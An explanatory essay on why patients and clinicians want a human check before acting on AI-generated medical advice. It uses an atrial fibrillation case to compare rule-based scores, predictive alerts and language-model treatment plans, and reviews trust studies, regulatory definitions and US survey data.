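# Why patients and clinicians want a human check before acting on AI-generated medical advice

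## Kinds of machine medical advice and forms of human check

Some medical software applies a rule that anyone can read, such as a guideline or a points score. Other programs use patterns learned from past patients' records to estimate a risk or classify an image. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce new text, can write a diagnosis or a treatment plan for one person. Many patients and clinicians will act on a published rule as it stands, but want a clinician to review an AI system's plan first. In this kind of review, called a human check, a clinician sees the output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect.

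### Three pieces of advice for one patient

Take a 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure, diabetes and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that more than doubles the risk of stroke. An anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, would lower that risk but make bleeding more likely, so her doctor has to judge whether her risk is high enough to justify the drug. The current European guideline, ESC (2024), from the European Society of Cardiology, proposes a points score called CHA2DS2-VA for this decision. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and an age of 65 to 74. An age of 75 or more earns two points, and so does an earlier stroke, mini-stroke or arterial clot. Her sum is short:

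1 (age 65–74) + 1 (high blood pressure) + 1 (diabetes) = 3

The ESC recommends an anticoagulant at 2 points or more and asks doctors to consider one at 1 point. She has 3 points, so the advice is to start one.

This is rule-based advice, meaning it follows from written steps open to inspection. (A risk calculator works similarly, using a published formula to turn a few facts about the patient into a risk figure.) She can redo the sum by hand and dispute what goes into it. High blood pressure counts only if resting readings exceeded 140/90 on at least two occasions or if she already takes treatment for it. If neither is true, she loses a point, but she can see that 2 points still put her at the cut-off.

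American doctors would give the same advice using a slightly different score. *Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, a summary of the American guideline for family doctors, gives the older CHA2DS2-VASc score, which adds a point for being female and sets the cut-off at 2 for men and 3 for women. She would score 4. The 2023 edition of that guideline still underlies the US quality measures in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026). The European score drops the point for sex, partly because it complicated practice. This moves nobody across the cut-off, because women lose a point but their cut-off is also one point lower.

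A transparent score can still be a mediocre predictor. The ESC calls the predictive value of these scores "generally modest". It gives its top grade of evidence to anticoagulants for patients at raised risk, but only level C, the lowest of three, to the cut-off of 2. It also tells clinicians to look for risks that the score leaves out, such as cancer and kidney disease, and warns that population studies cannot determine the level of risk at which a particular person should start treatment. Her doctor therefore still has to use some judgment after calculating the score, though both of them can see exactly what it covers.

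Some months later she is in hospital with pneumonia. A predictive model trained on past patients' data estimates her risk of serious deterioration at 31%, and the ward receives an alert because the hospital has set the limit at 25%. (These figures are invented, but hospitals run alerts of this type for sepsis and other emergencies.) She can confirm that 31 is more than 25, but she cannot work out why the figure is 31. It depends on learned weights, possibly across hundreds of measurements, and the developer may keep those weights secret. Even with the weights, nobody could work through a large model on paper. The hospital can rerun the software on the same data, and a fixed model will normally return 31 again. It can also count how often past alerts proved right. Both are useful checks on the tool, but neither gives her or her doctor a chain of steps to follow in her own case.

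Before the patient goes home, a doctor gives her notes to a language model and asks for a treatment plan. The plan specifies an anticoagulant and a dose, and includes stopping one of her blood-pressure tablets and testing her kidneys in three months. This is a generated recommendation, meaning that an AI system composed it for one patient and no one approved it in advance. The doctor can check every factual statement in the plan, including her score of 3, which it may well quote correctly. But the reasons given in the plan are also generated text, and they may not be what produced the dose.

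Running the request again may not reproduce the plan either. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models explains that the model draws each next word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so an identical prompt with identical settings can produce different text. How often the medical advice itself changes varies widely. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* tested several models four times on each of 107 cases of liver, pancreas and bile-duct cancer. Later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of cases on average for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* used four hospital decisions chosen because they had no single right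 answer, and found that individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time over five identical requests.

Other studies found more consistent answers. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave the same treatment recommendation in all ten runs, while smaller models gave contradictory ones. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of work on cancer-team meetings, reports that the share of fully consistent answers ranged from 32% (ChatGPT, breast cancer) to 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, head and neck cancer). Consistency therefore depends on the model and the question, and developers can probably improve it.

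Consistency alone would not show that a model's advice is sound, however. In the liver and pancreas cases, Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent model and matched the hospital team's decision in 72 of 107 cases, while GPT-4o was the least consistent and matched it in 78. That gap is too small to rank the two, but it gives no sign that more consistent answers were better. Doctors disagree with each other too. The difference, according to *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, is that a clinician can explain the reasoning and put the disagreement in context.

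### Open rules and threshold alerts

Two properties of this advice are easy to confuse: whether people can inspect the steps that lead to it, and whether it is threshold-based, meaning that it is issued when a number crosses a set limit. The stroke score has both properties, which probably adds to the confusion. The ward alert has a threshold but no inspectable steps. Some rules are fully open and involve no number, such as a warning that a patient with asthma should not receive certain beta-blockers.

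| | Fires when a number crosses a limit | Does not depend on a limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps open to inspection** | Stroke score of 2 or more | Warning about a drug unsuitable in asthma |
| **Steps not open to inspection** | Ward alert from a large learned model | Treatment plan from a language model |

If the woman accepts the stroke score but wants a doctor's opinion on the ward alert, the threshold cannot be the reason, because both have one. Some rules learned from data can still be inspected, since a learned model with five inputs can be printed as a formula. Even a simple score is opaque to a patient whose hospital displays only the result.

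Surveys of the public tend to vary several features of machine advice at once. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) told participants that risk calculators "use simple math" and so can easily explain their results. They said that AI learns from large amounts of data and can't always explain the rules behind a prediction. A participant who preferred the calculator might have been reacting to the difference in explanation, to the fact that AI learns from data, or to the word "AI".

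US regulation uses a weaker standard of openness than the pencil test. Some decision software for clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation. For that condition, the US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends that the software show what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. A learned model could in principle meet all of these recommendations without anyone being able to redo its calculation.

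The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the condition even when its documentation is good, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to enforce them if the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

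### How much the clinician decides

The treatment plan could reach the patient with very different amounts of human involvement. At one end, a clinician decides without any software output. In the next case, the clinician sees a score or an alert from a tool, weighs it with everything else and makes the decision.

The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set American clinicians use to report their services, divides that second arrangement into assistive and augmentative software. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without a score or a conclusion, while augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, but still leaves the conclusion to someone else.

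A further step is to have a language model write the plan and require a doctor to sign it before it is carried out. The AMA describes this as Level I of its autonomous category, in which a clinician must use judgement to implement or reject the recommendation. The FDA likewise expects a clinician to review, revise and finalise the plan in its own example, a program that drafts treatment plans for patients with cognitive impairment.

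Some software makes decisions that a clinician may override. At the AMA's Level II, the software gives the clinician a reasonable chance to stop an action before it begins, for instance through a warning. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless someone intervenes.

A doctor can refuse a plan under either approval or override, but the two differ in what happens if the doctor does nothing. Under approval, an unread plan is not carried out and the patient gets no new tablets, whereas under override it goes ahead. Only approval therefore meets the definition of a human check without further conditions. Level II counts as a human check if a clinician reviews the plan in time. At Level III, any review of an individual action comes after it has started, and the AMA expects physicians to judge performance over several interventions, which is closer to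 supervising a system than to checking a case.

The last kind is the autonomous system in the strict sense, whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. One existing example is a technician-operated tool that has FDA clearance to diagnose diabetic eye disease without advice from an eye specialist (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*). The AMA uses "autonomous" more broadly, applying it to all three of its levels, including the one where nothing happens until a clinician agrees.

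Researchers often call a clinician's involvement a "human in the loop". Bracic and colleagues use the term for something close to a human check, in which a clinician evaluates an AI recommendation and then implements, modifies or rejects it. But they told participants in their experiment only whether a clinician was present during the visit, and a clinician can be present without reviewing the recommendation. A clinician can also sign off on a recommendation without reviewing it carefully. The FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and notes that it can lead them to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no prompt appeared. Both errors are more likely when people are rushed.

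### What the studies measure

Researchers who want to know whether a patient accepts the plan can ask about at least five things, and studies differ in which they cover.

- Trust is her stated belief that she can depend on the advice or its source.
- Intention is her statement that she would act on it, for example by starting the tablets.
- Preference is her choice among alternatives, such as a doctor with a risk calculator over a doctor with AI.
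- Reliance is what she does: she follows the advice, whether or not it is right.
- Adoption is the use of a system in real care by patients, clinicians or institutions.

None of these guarantees another. She may trust the plan but never start the tablets because she fears bleeding, or distrust it but take them because her doctor insists. A hospital can adopt an alert that its nurses ignore. Even the three that a questionnaire can measure may differ, as trust and preference did for Rossi and colleagues, who asked about each separately. Bracic and colleagues measured preference by asking people to choose between two imagined visits, and trust by asking them to rate their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Neither team observed whether anyone took or refused treatment.

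The number of billing codes for AI services is only an indirect sign of adoption. The AMA's panel has accepted 43 such codes, up from one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. A code allows a clinic to report a service, but the number of codes doesn't measure how many clinics do so.

Much of the evidence on patients comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers describe an imagined case, randomly vary a detail such as who or what produced the advice, and compare participants' answers. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to that detail, at least for imagined cases and stated answers.

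Such studies often report an odds ratio. If 80 of 100 people trust one source, the odds of trust are 80 to 20, or 4. If 60 of 100 trust another, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio for the second source against the first is 1.5 divided by 4, or about 0.38. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In this example, the share of people who trust the source drops from 80% for the first to 60% for the second, so a ratio of 0.38 does not mean that trust fell by 62%.

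## Reasons for trusting a rule and checking a new recommendation

The woman with atrial fibrillation might start an anticoagulant because her stroke score is 3, but refuse to start the same drug on a language model's plan until a doctor has read it. At least six arguments could justify her choice. Four concern the risk that the plan is wrong. The other two, about responsibility and being listened to, would apply even if the plan were perfect.

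### Validating a rule once

The stroke score works the same way for everyone, so researchers can compare its predictions with what happened to thousands of patients and publish the result. Her doctor still has to confirm the inputs and consider whether she resembles the people in those studies, but does not have to test the score again. Her treatment plan did not exist until the model wrote it, so nobody has tested it. A doctor who reviews the plan is checking it for one patient, as researchers checked the score for everyone who uses it.

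*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) is a conceptual paper on when people are justified in relying on generative AI. It contrasts many earlier decision tools, which produced bounded predictions or classifications, with generative AI, which produces open-ended claims and explanations. A hospital can test an alert across the whole range of its outputs but cannot test every plan that a language model might write, and good results on one kind of case may not carry over to a similar one.

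In principle, hospitals could validate the system instead of each plan. They could run it on thousands of old cases, ask specialists to mark the results, and accept new plans if the error rate is low enough. Medicine already treats doctors this way, since examiners test a sample of a trainee's judgments and then let her make new ones. Validation makes the difference between trusting a rule and trusting a new recommendation one of degree rather than kind. But a low average error rate does not show which plans are wrong. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a source can be reliable on average without any sign of where it stops being reliable.

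Rules have that problem too, and some, like the ESC's cut-off, have less evidence behind them than their users may assume. If people trust rules because they have been validated, they should be as wary of a new score as of a new AI model, and they should want a human check less as a system builds up a good published record. They should also treat the ward alert more like the score than like the plan, because a hospital can check the alert's past record.

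### Inspecting the reasoning

With an open rule, the patient and her doctor can find mistakes themselves. For example, she can recalculate her stroke score. She cannot check the dose in the generated plan this way, so she relies on a doctor's review instead.

Doctors seem to want an AI system's reasoning most when they disagree with its answer. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025) preferred to understand the reasoning when the system's answer differed from their own assessment. One said that physicians would at first be sceptical of an unexplained diagnosis quite different from their own. Another conceded that many things physicians believe they do correctly may be flawed.

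As that concession suggests, the main difficulty with this argument is that doctors' reasoning is also hard to inspect. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue that people overestimate how well they understand it. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. In one, participants rated their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, wrote out the steps, and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and they fell further for the doctor. Participants had believed that they understood the doctor better, which made them less willing to use the algorithm.

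The researchers then tried explaining how each provider works. One explanation of the algorithm said only that it compares a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles, and reports a high risk if the mole looks more like the cancerous ones. Without an explanation, participants were less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.08 in another. With an explanation, the gaps shrank to 0.01 and 0.58. The team also ran Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times. An advertisement that briefly described the comparison with cancerous moles drew clicks 6.36% of the time, against 3.29% for one that did not. (A click shows interest in an app, which is some way short of relying on its diagnosis.)

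These results suggest that people want to feel they understand a decision. They give much less support to the idea that people want to inspect it, since nobody who read about the library of moles could have checked a single result. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (2024) suggests that the gap between doctors and algorithms exists because people project their own way of thinking onto other humans and mistake this for understanding.

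This feeling may add to the appeal of even the stroke score. The woman can add up her points, but she probably could not explain why an earlier stroke earns two points and diabetes only one. Cadario and colleagues compared algorithms with doctors, not with published scores, so their experiments don't show how much of a score's appeal comes from an illusion of understanding. If people need to be able to inspect the reasoning themselves, a one-line description of an AI system should reduce demand for a check only a little, while steps they can redo should reduce it a lot. If the feeling of understanding is enough, either should work.

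### Uniqueness neglect

A patient may also worry that a machine will treat her as an average case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, called this worry uniqueness neglect and tested it in a series of experiments. Participants were less likely to use care from a machine than the same care from a person. They would also pay more to switch from a machine to a human than the reverse.

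Their fourth study asked people to choose among three providers that differed in type (human or machine), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). From the choices, the researchers worked out how strongly each feature attracted or repelled people. The average was −29.78 for a machine in place of a human, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for price. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) interpret these figures to mean that provider type mattered most, with accuracy a close second. But the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, was 52.23 for provider type and only 10.94 for accuracy. Nearly everyone wanted accuracy, but opinions about machines varied so much that some participants probably preferred them.

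In later studies, Longoni and colleagues looked for the cause. They found stronger resistance among people who considered themselves more unusual, and a statistical analysis traced the resistance to concern about uniqueness. It disappeared when they described the machine's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the machine only supported a human provider's decision, which is close to a human check. In a summary from NYU Stern, his business school, Bonezzi said that getting physicians to verify and endorse AI recommendations would be key to building trust.

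Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider, provided the AI is better*, re-examined three of the experiments on this resistance, which covered skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and heart surgery. Participants had compared a human provider with a second provider, either human or machine, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. When the second provider was a machine with a better record, the average answers ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, so people on average preferred the machine in every case. Accuracy had two to three times the effect of provider type in these experiments.

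Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They had argued that people favour a superior machine less strongly than an equally superior human, and that a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh this. Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification and still thought uniqueness neglect was a very promising explanation. By the end, the two teams largely agreed that people mark a provider down for being a machine, but that better performance can make up for it.

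However, uniqueness neglect has a serious problem as an explanation of why people trust rules. The stroke score uses six facts about the woman and gives the same result to everyone who shares them. A predictive model could use far more, including her other drugs. If she objected only to having her particular circumstances neglected, she should object most to the score and least to the generated plan, which the model composed from her own notes. In the 2019 experiments, describing care as personalised was enough to remove resistance.

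The argument could still hold if patients expect a doctor to adjust the rule for them, as the ESC asks doctors to do, or if patients can see what the score omits and raise it themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but they depend on the arguments about doctors and about inspection. Uniqueness neglect alone implies that people who consider themselves unusual should want a doctor to review a simple score at least as much as a detailed model.

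*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the worry may depend on who forms the judgment. Participants in Germany imagined four eye consultations in which a doctor always made the final decision. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, concern about uniqueness averaged 3.24 out of 7 when the AI suggested a diagnosis to the doctor and 2.93 when it only highlighted features in the images. In the second, with 570 participants, this difference appeared only when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggestion together, not when the doctor assessed the images alone first. The differences were small, and willingness to follow the advice did not change significantly in either experiment. Still, the number of facts the AI took into account does not easily explain the differences in concern.

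### Someone to answer for the decision

If the anticoagulant causes a serious bleed, the woman will want to know who decided she should take it. A doctor can give reasons, apologise and face a complaint. The ESC publishes its score under its own name, and the doctor is responsible for applying it properly. Nobody has approved the generated plan before a clinician reviews it, so the review also establishes who is responsible for it.

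*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Healthcare and the Bioethics Challenges It Presents* (2023) notes that a clinician's explanation may be imperfect, but the clinician is responsible for the decision and can usually explain it coherently if necessary. This might account for the double standard Cadario and colleagues found. Patients may tolerate unclear reasoning from someone who has to answer for the outcome. If so, they would probably want a named clinician to approve a plan even when the AI is known to be more accurate.

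But a signature can give the patient someone to blame without making her any safer. A doctor with two minutes to spare and no way of telling how the model chose the dose answers for the plan mostly in name. Nor does responsibility require review of every case. A hospital or a manufacturer could accept liability for all of a system's plans, much as a manufacturer can answer for a faulty pacemaker. Patients who mainly want someone to answer for mistakes should find that arrangement acceptable. (Clinicians have a legal stake of their own, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) examines how people judge a doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice before a patient came to harm.)

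### Fluent mistakes

The stroke score can go wrong in only a few ways. Someone can enter the wrong age, add incorrectly or use the score for a patient unlike those in the original studies. A language model can also invent facts. The plan might state that the woman's kidneys were normal last month when nobody had tested them, and the sentence would read as smoothly as the true ones around it.

Karnatak and colleagues cite research in which readers found fluent, confident wording credible even when it was unrelated to accuracy. They want a system to signal its limits in a way the user can act on, for instance with a message telling the doctor to confirm the kidney result before prescribing, and to maintain that signal when the user asks a follow-up question. They also want users to be able to trace each claim to its evidence. A citation alone is not enough for this, because the cited source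 may not support the claim.

The danger of fluent mistakes justifies a check but does not explain well why people ask for one. If smooth wording persuades readers, patients should trust the generated plan more than a bare score, and ask for a review only if they know that language models can invent facts. If this were why people ask, demand for a check would rise with experience of such errors, and people who had never seen one might not ask at all.

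The reviewing doctor reads the same fluent text and may miss the same mistakes. Even a plain label can mislead doctors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), most physicians, whatever they thought of AI, gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Some members of the public told Schaffernak and colleagues that they worried about wrong AI output biasing the doctor, and indicated that they would trust the doctor more if he or she judged independently.

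### Being heard by a person

Some patients may want a doctor involved because they want to talk to one. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients and family members to rate their comfort with five uses of AI from 1 to 5. Software that took notes during a visit averaged 4.24. A program that spotted a slipped disc the radiologist had missed on a scan, and then confirmed, averaged 4.00. Comfort was slightly lower for a program that prompted a doctor to offer an HIV test (3.94) and for a chatbot that commented on a patient's records (3.68).

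By far the lowest rating, 1.68, went to a computer-generated human figure that told a patient by video that she had diabetes. A doctor had already made the diagnosis but was not there when the patient heard it. The group therefore objected most to a case in which a human had settled the medical question. The sample had only 17 people, 11 of them with a master's degree or higher, so the averages are a poor guide to public opinion, but they do show that accuracy and human contact can be separate concerns.

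A specialist in another building could also review the woman's plan without speaking to her, while a nurse could listen to her for half an hour with no power to change it. If she mainly wants to be heard, she should be satisfied with the nurse but not the specialist, and she should also dislike a stroke score that arrives on a screen with nobody to discuss it. This weakens the argument as a case for a human check, because it supports a conversation, which may or may not include a review. A conversation can still improve the review, for example if she mentions a recent fall that is missing from her notes.

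Some patients would rather not discuss their condition with a clinician. Longoni and colleagues expect that many people may prefer an algorithm's judgment when the condition carries a stigma, as sexually transmitted diseases do.

### When a check pays

A small model shows how the arguments about mistakes fit together. Suppose that advice is wrong with probability p and that following wrong advice does harm H. A reviewer catches a share d of the errors. The same reviewer wrongly overrides a share f of the correct advice, doing harm K each time, and each review costs c. The check pays when

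p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·K + c

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents. The right side is the harm from overriding good advice plus the cost of the reviewer's time.

In this invented example, each review counts as a loss of 1 unit, following wrong advice as a loss of 100, and overriding correct advice as a loss of 50. The reviewer catches half of all errors and overrides 1% of correct advice. The validated rule is wrong for 1% of patients, and the generated recommendation is wrong for 10%.

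| | Validated rule | Generated recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm prevented** (p·d·H) | 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 | 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 |
| **Harm from wrong overrides** ((1 − p)·f·K) | 0.99 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.495 | 0.90 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.45 |
| **Cost of review** (c) | 1 | 1 |
| **Net result of checking** | −0.995 | +3.55 |

On these figures, checking the rule is not worthwhile even if the reviewer catches every error, because the check would prevent 1 unit of harm while its burdens would total 1.495. Checking the generated recommendation is well worthwhile. With everything else unchanged, it would stop being worthwhile if the error rate fell below about 3%, or if the reviewer caught fewer than 14.5% of the errors or overrode more than about 9% of the correct plans.

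The formula is the same whether the advice comes from a rule or from AI. If following the rule's wrong advice did 300 units of harm instead of 100, checking the rule would be just about worthwhile. A very accurate AI system used for minor decisions would not need a check.

People have most reason to want a check on a generated recommendation because its error rate may be high, but opaque reasoning and fluent mistakes make those errors harder to catch. In the model, if the reviewer caught only 10% of them, the check would prevent 1 unit of harm but its drawbacks would amount to 1.45 units, so it would not be worthwhile even if one plan in ten were wrong. Making the reviewer more suspicious may not help much, since a suspicious reviewer will probably also override more good plans.

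Hospitals often won't know a new system's error rate. Carefully reviewing its first few hundred plans would help them estimate it, which is a reason to start with a check that might later prove unnecessary. The formula does not include responsibility or the wish to be heard. Someone who values either could reasonably want a clinician involved even if the clinician caught no errors.

### Predictions that the evidence can test

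Doctors and AI systems differ in almost every way, so most of these arguments predict the same result when researchers compare the two. Comparisons that change fewer things at once can distinguish between the arguments.

Researchers could offer people two tools with the same published accuracy, only one of which has steps they can follow. If people trust a tool because it has been validated, they should treat the two alike. If their trust depends on being able to inspect the steps, or feeling that they can, they should want a doctor's check mainly for the tool they can't follow. Researchers could then call the tool they can follow "AI" to test whether the name alone puts people off.

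A different experiment could offer patients the review and the conversation separately. In one version, a clinician approves the plan out of the patient's sight. In the other, a clinician discusses the plan with the patient but cannot change it. People worried about errors would probably choose the first, and those who want to be heard would probably choose the second.

How hospitals use existing systems could also show why they keep a clinician's check. If the clinician is there to catch errors, hospitals would probably relax the check as a system's record improves. If the clinician is there to answer for the decision, better accuracy should make little difference until someone else accepts that responsibility.

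## Surveys of what patients will accept

Surveys can show how many people share the woman's wish for a doctor's review, and for which tasks, but they are worse at showing why. The large US polls of 2026 covered AI but not points scores or risk calculators, so a respondent who said a human should review AI's work might say the same about a simple rule.

### Eight tasks, with and without a review

Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, published in October 2026, gives the most detailed breakdown. Pew asked 3,488 US adults about eight tasks. For each one, people could say they were open to AI doing it alone, open to it if a human did a final review, or not open to it at all. The last column below, calculated from Pew's figures, shows what share of the people open to AI doing the task want the review. For scheduling, that is 44 ÷ (29 + 44), or 60%.

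| Task | AI alone | AI with a final human review | Not open to it | Share of open respondents who want review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% | 60% |
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% | 67% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% | 76% |
| Taking notes in an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% | 81% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% | 87% |
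| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% | 88% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% | 91% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% | 94% |

(The remaining 8% to 11% in each row gave none of these answers.)

Only 3% of respondents would accept a diagnosis from AI alone. Another 47% would accept one if a human reviewed it, and 41% do not want AI to diagnose at all, even with a review. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* understates this opposition by describing the 41% as people who don't want AI making a diagnosis "on its own". That description fits 88% of respondents, because it also applies to the 47% who want a review.

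The last column only partly supports the idea that people accept rules but want a check on new judgments. Demand for review is much higher for a diagnosis, which is a new judgment about one patient, than for a refill, which usually repeats a decision a doctor has already made. But translation and insurance claims don't fit the idea well. AI translating for a patient composes new sentences that nobody has approved in advance, yet 26% would let it do so alone, almost as many as for scheduling. Insurance claims are supposed to follow the written terms of a policy, so the responses ought to look more like those for refills. Instead, claims drew the most outright rejection of any task, possibly because people suspect that an insurer's AI would serve the insurer.

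The stakes explain the order better, and Pew Research Center interprets its results this way. A wrong diagnosis or a refused claim can do great harm, whereas a patient can usually correct a badly chosen appointment with a phone call. Under the model of when a check is worthwhile, greater harm from an error justifies more checking even if AI makes mistakes equally often at every task. People could therefore give these answers without caring whether the AI follows a rule. Translation still doesn't quite fit this explanation, since a mistranslated dose could be dangerous, though respondents may not have thought of that.

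Forty-four percent want a human to review AI's scheduling, even though scheduling involves almost no medical judgment, so some of the demand for a check may be a general wariness of AI. Some may also come from the question's format, because the review is a sensible-sounding middle option and respondents give up nothing by choosing it.

*Methodology* (Pasquini, 2026) gives the survey's margin of error as 1.8 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps between tasks. Who takes part is a harder problem. Of the people sampled from Pew's standing panel, 86% responded, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pollsters can weight their results to match the population on traits such as age and education, but people who join a panel, and mostly answer online, may still feel differently about AI from people who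 don't join.

### Why the polls disagree about comfort

In the same survey, 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% would be comfortable. A few months later, a West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America survey of 5,330 adults appeared to find the opposite: 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

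Most of the disagreement probably comes from the wording of the questions. Pew Research Center's *Adults with more education and higher incomes are slightly more comfortable* gives its wording as "if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments", which doesn't specify that the doctor will review what the AI produces. Some respondents may have pictured a doctor typing symptoms into a chatbot and reading out the answer. The West Health-Gallup question gives AI the larger role of making the decision, but specifies that the doctor can overrule it. People seem to respond more to that assurance than to whether the doctor or the AI nominally decides.

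Pew's results support this explanation. Half of its respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis if a review was an option, while 30% were comfortable with it when the question didn't mention review. The same people answered both questions in the same week of June, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap. But some of the gap might come from asking about openness in one question and comfort in the other, since patients can be open to something without being comfortable with it.

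The West Health-Gallup poll also asked about two specific uses, and offered three arrangements for each. These are the shares who said they would be comfortable, as Thompson reports them:

| | AI decides, doctor can override | Doctor decides with some help from AI | No doctor involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewing images such as X-rays** | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| **Decisions about medication** | 49% | 45% | 11% |

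Pew's table shows that respondents were much less comfortable when no doctor was involved. The first two columns are more surprising. A doctor who makes the decision with some help from AI has much more control than one who can only override a decision AI has already made. Yet respondents were no more comfortable with the first arrangement, and for medication they were slightly less so. Perhaps the word "override" reassured them because it makes clear that the doctor has the final say. Or perhaps people don't distinguish between the two arrangements when a pollster describes each in a sentence.

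The 56% who said they were comfortable were not necessarily endorsing a human check, because a doctor can have the power to override a decision without looking at the case. They may have assumed that the doctor would read every AI decision, or they may have been content to know that somebody could step in. A hospital that gave its doctors an override button and no time to use it would meet the question's wording, but many of these respondents would probably feel misled.

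Neither poll seems to have told people how accurate the AI was, so respondents had to guess, which could make a large difference to their answers. In an experiment covered by Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), accuracy mattered more than any other feature of the AI, although a clinician's presence also mattered a lot.

In a separate West Health and Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, only 36% thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 56% of patients who said they would be comfortable, although news coverage presented the difference as a 20-point gap between patients and doctors. Because the national figure for patients is only just over half, a clinician whose patients are somewhat warier than average could be right not to expect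 most of them to be comfortable. Clinicians do seem to underestimate patients' comfort, but the 20-point difference doesn't measure by how much.

### What people expect AI to change

On the whole, people don't expect AI to make diagnosis less accurate, so fear of misdiagnosis is probably not their main reason for wanting a review. When Pew Research Center asked how AI would affect the accuracy of diagnoses, 29% said it would make it better, 24% said worse, and 31% were unsure. People were much more pessimistic about the relationship between patient and doctor, which 47% expected to get worse and 10% to get better, and about the security of patients' information, which 51% expected to get worse and 8% to get better.

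These answers support the argument about being heard more than the argument about mistakes. They also fit the discomfort that Foresman and colleagues found with a computer-generated figure delivering a diagnosis. But the link is indirect, because Pew's published totals don't show whether the people who fear for the relationship are the same people who want the review. A patient can also believe, without contradiction, that AI will make diagnosis more accurate on average and still want a doctor to check her own case for the occasional error. She may even expect better accuracy because she assumes that doctors will be checking.

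Of those surveyed, 37% thought AI would improve patients' health outcomes, 36% thought it would worsen them, and 26% thought it would make little difference.

Among adults under 30, 23% were comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. This suggests that resistance may not fade as people who grew up with AI replace those who didn't. The share of young adults who expected AI to worsen health outcomes also rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while the over-65s became more hopeful. The difference in comfort was larger by income than by age, with 43% of upper-income adults comfortable and 22% of lower-income adults. Men were also more comfortable than women, by 36% to 24%.

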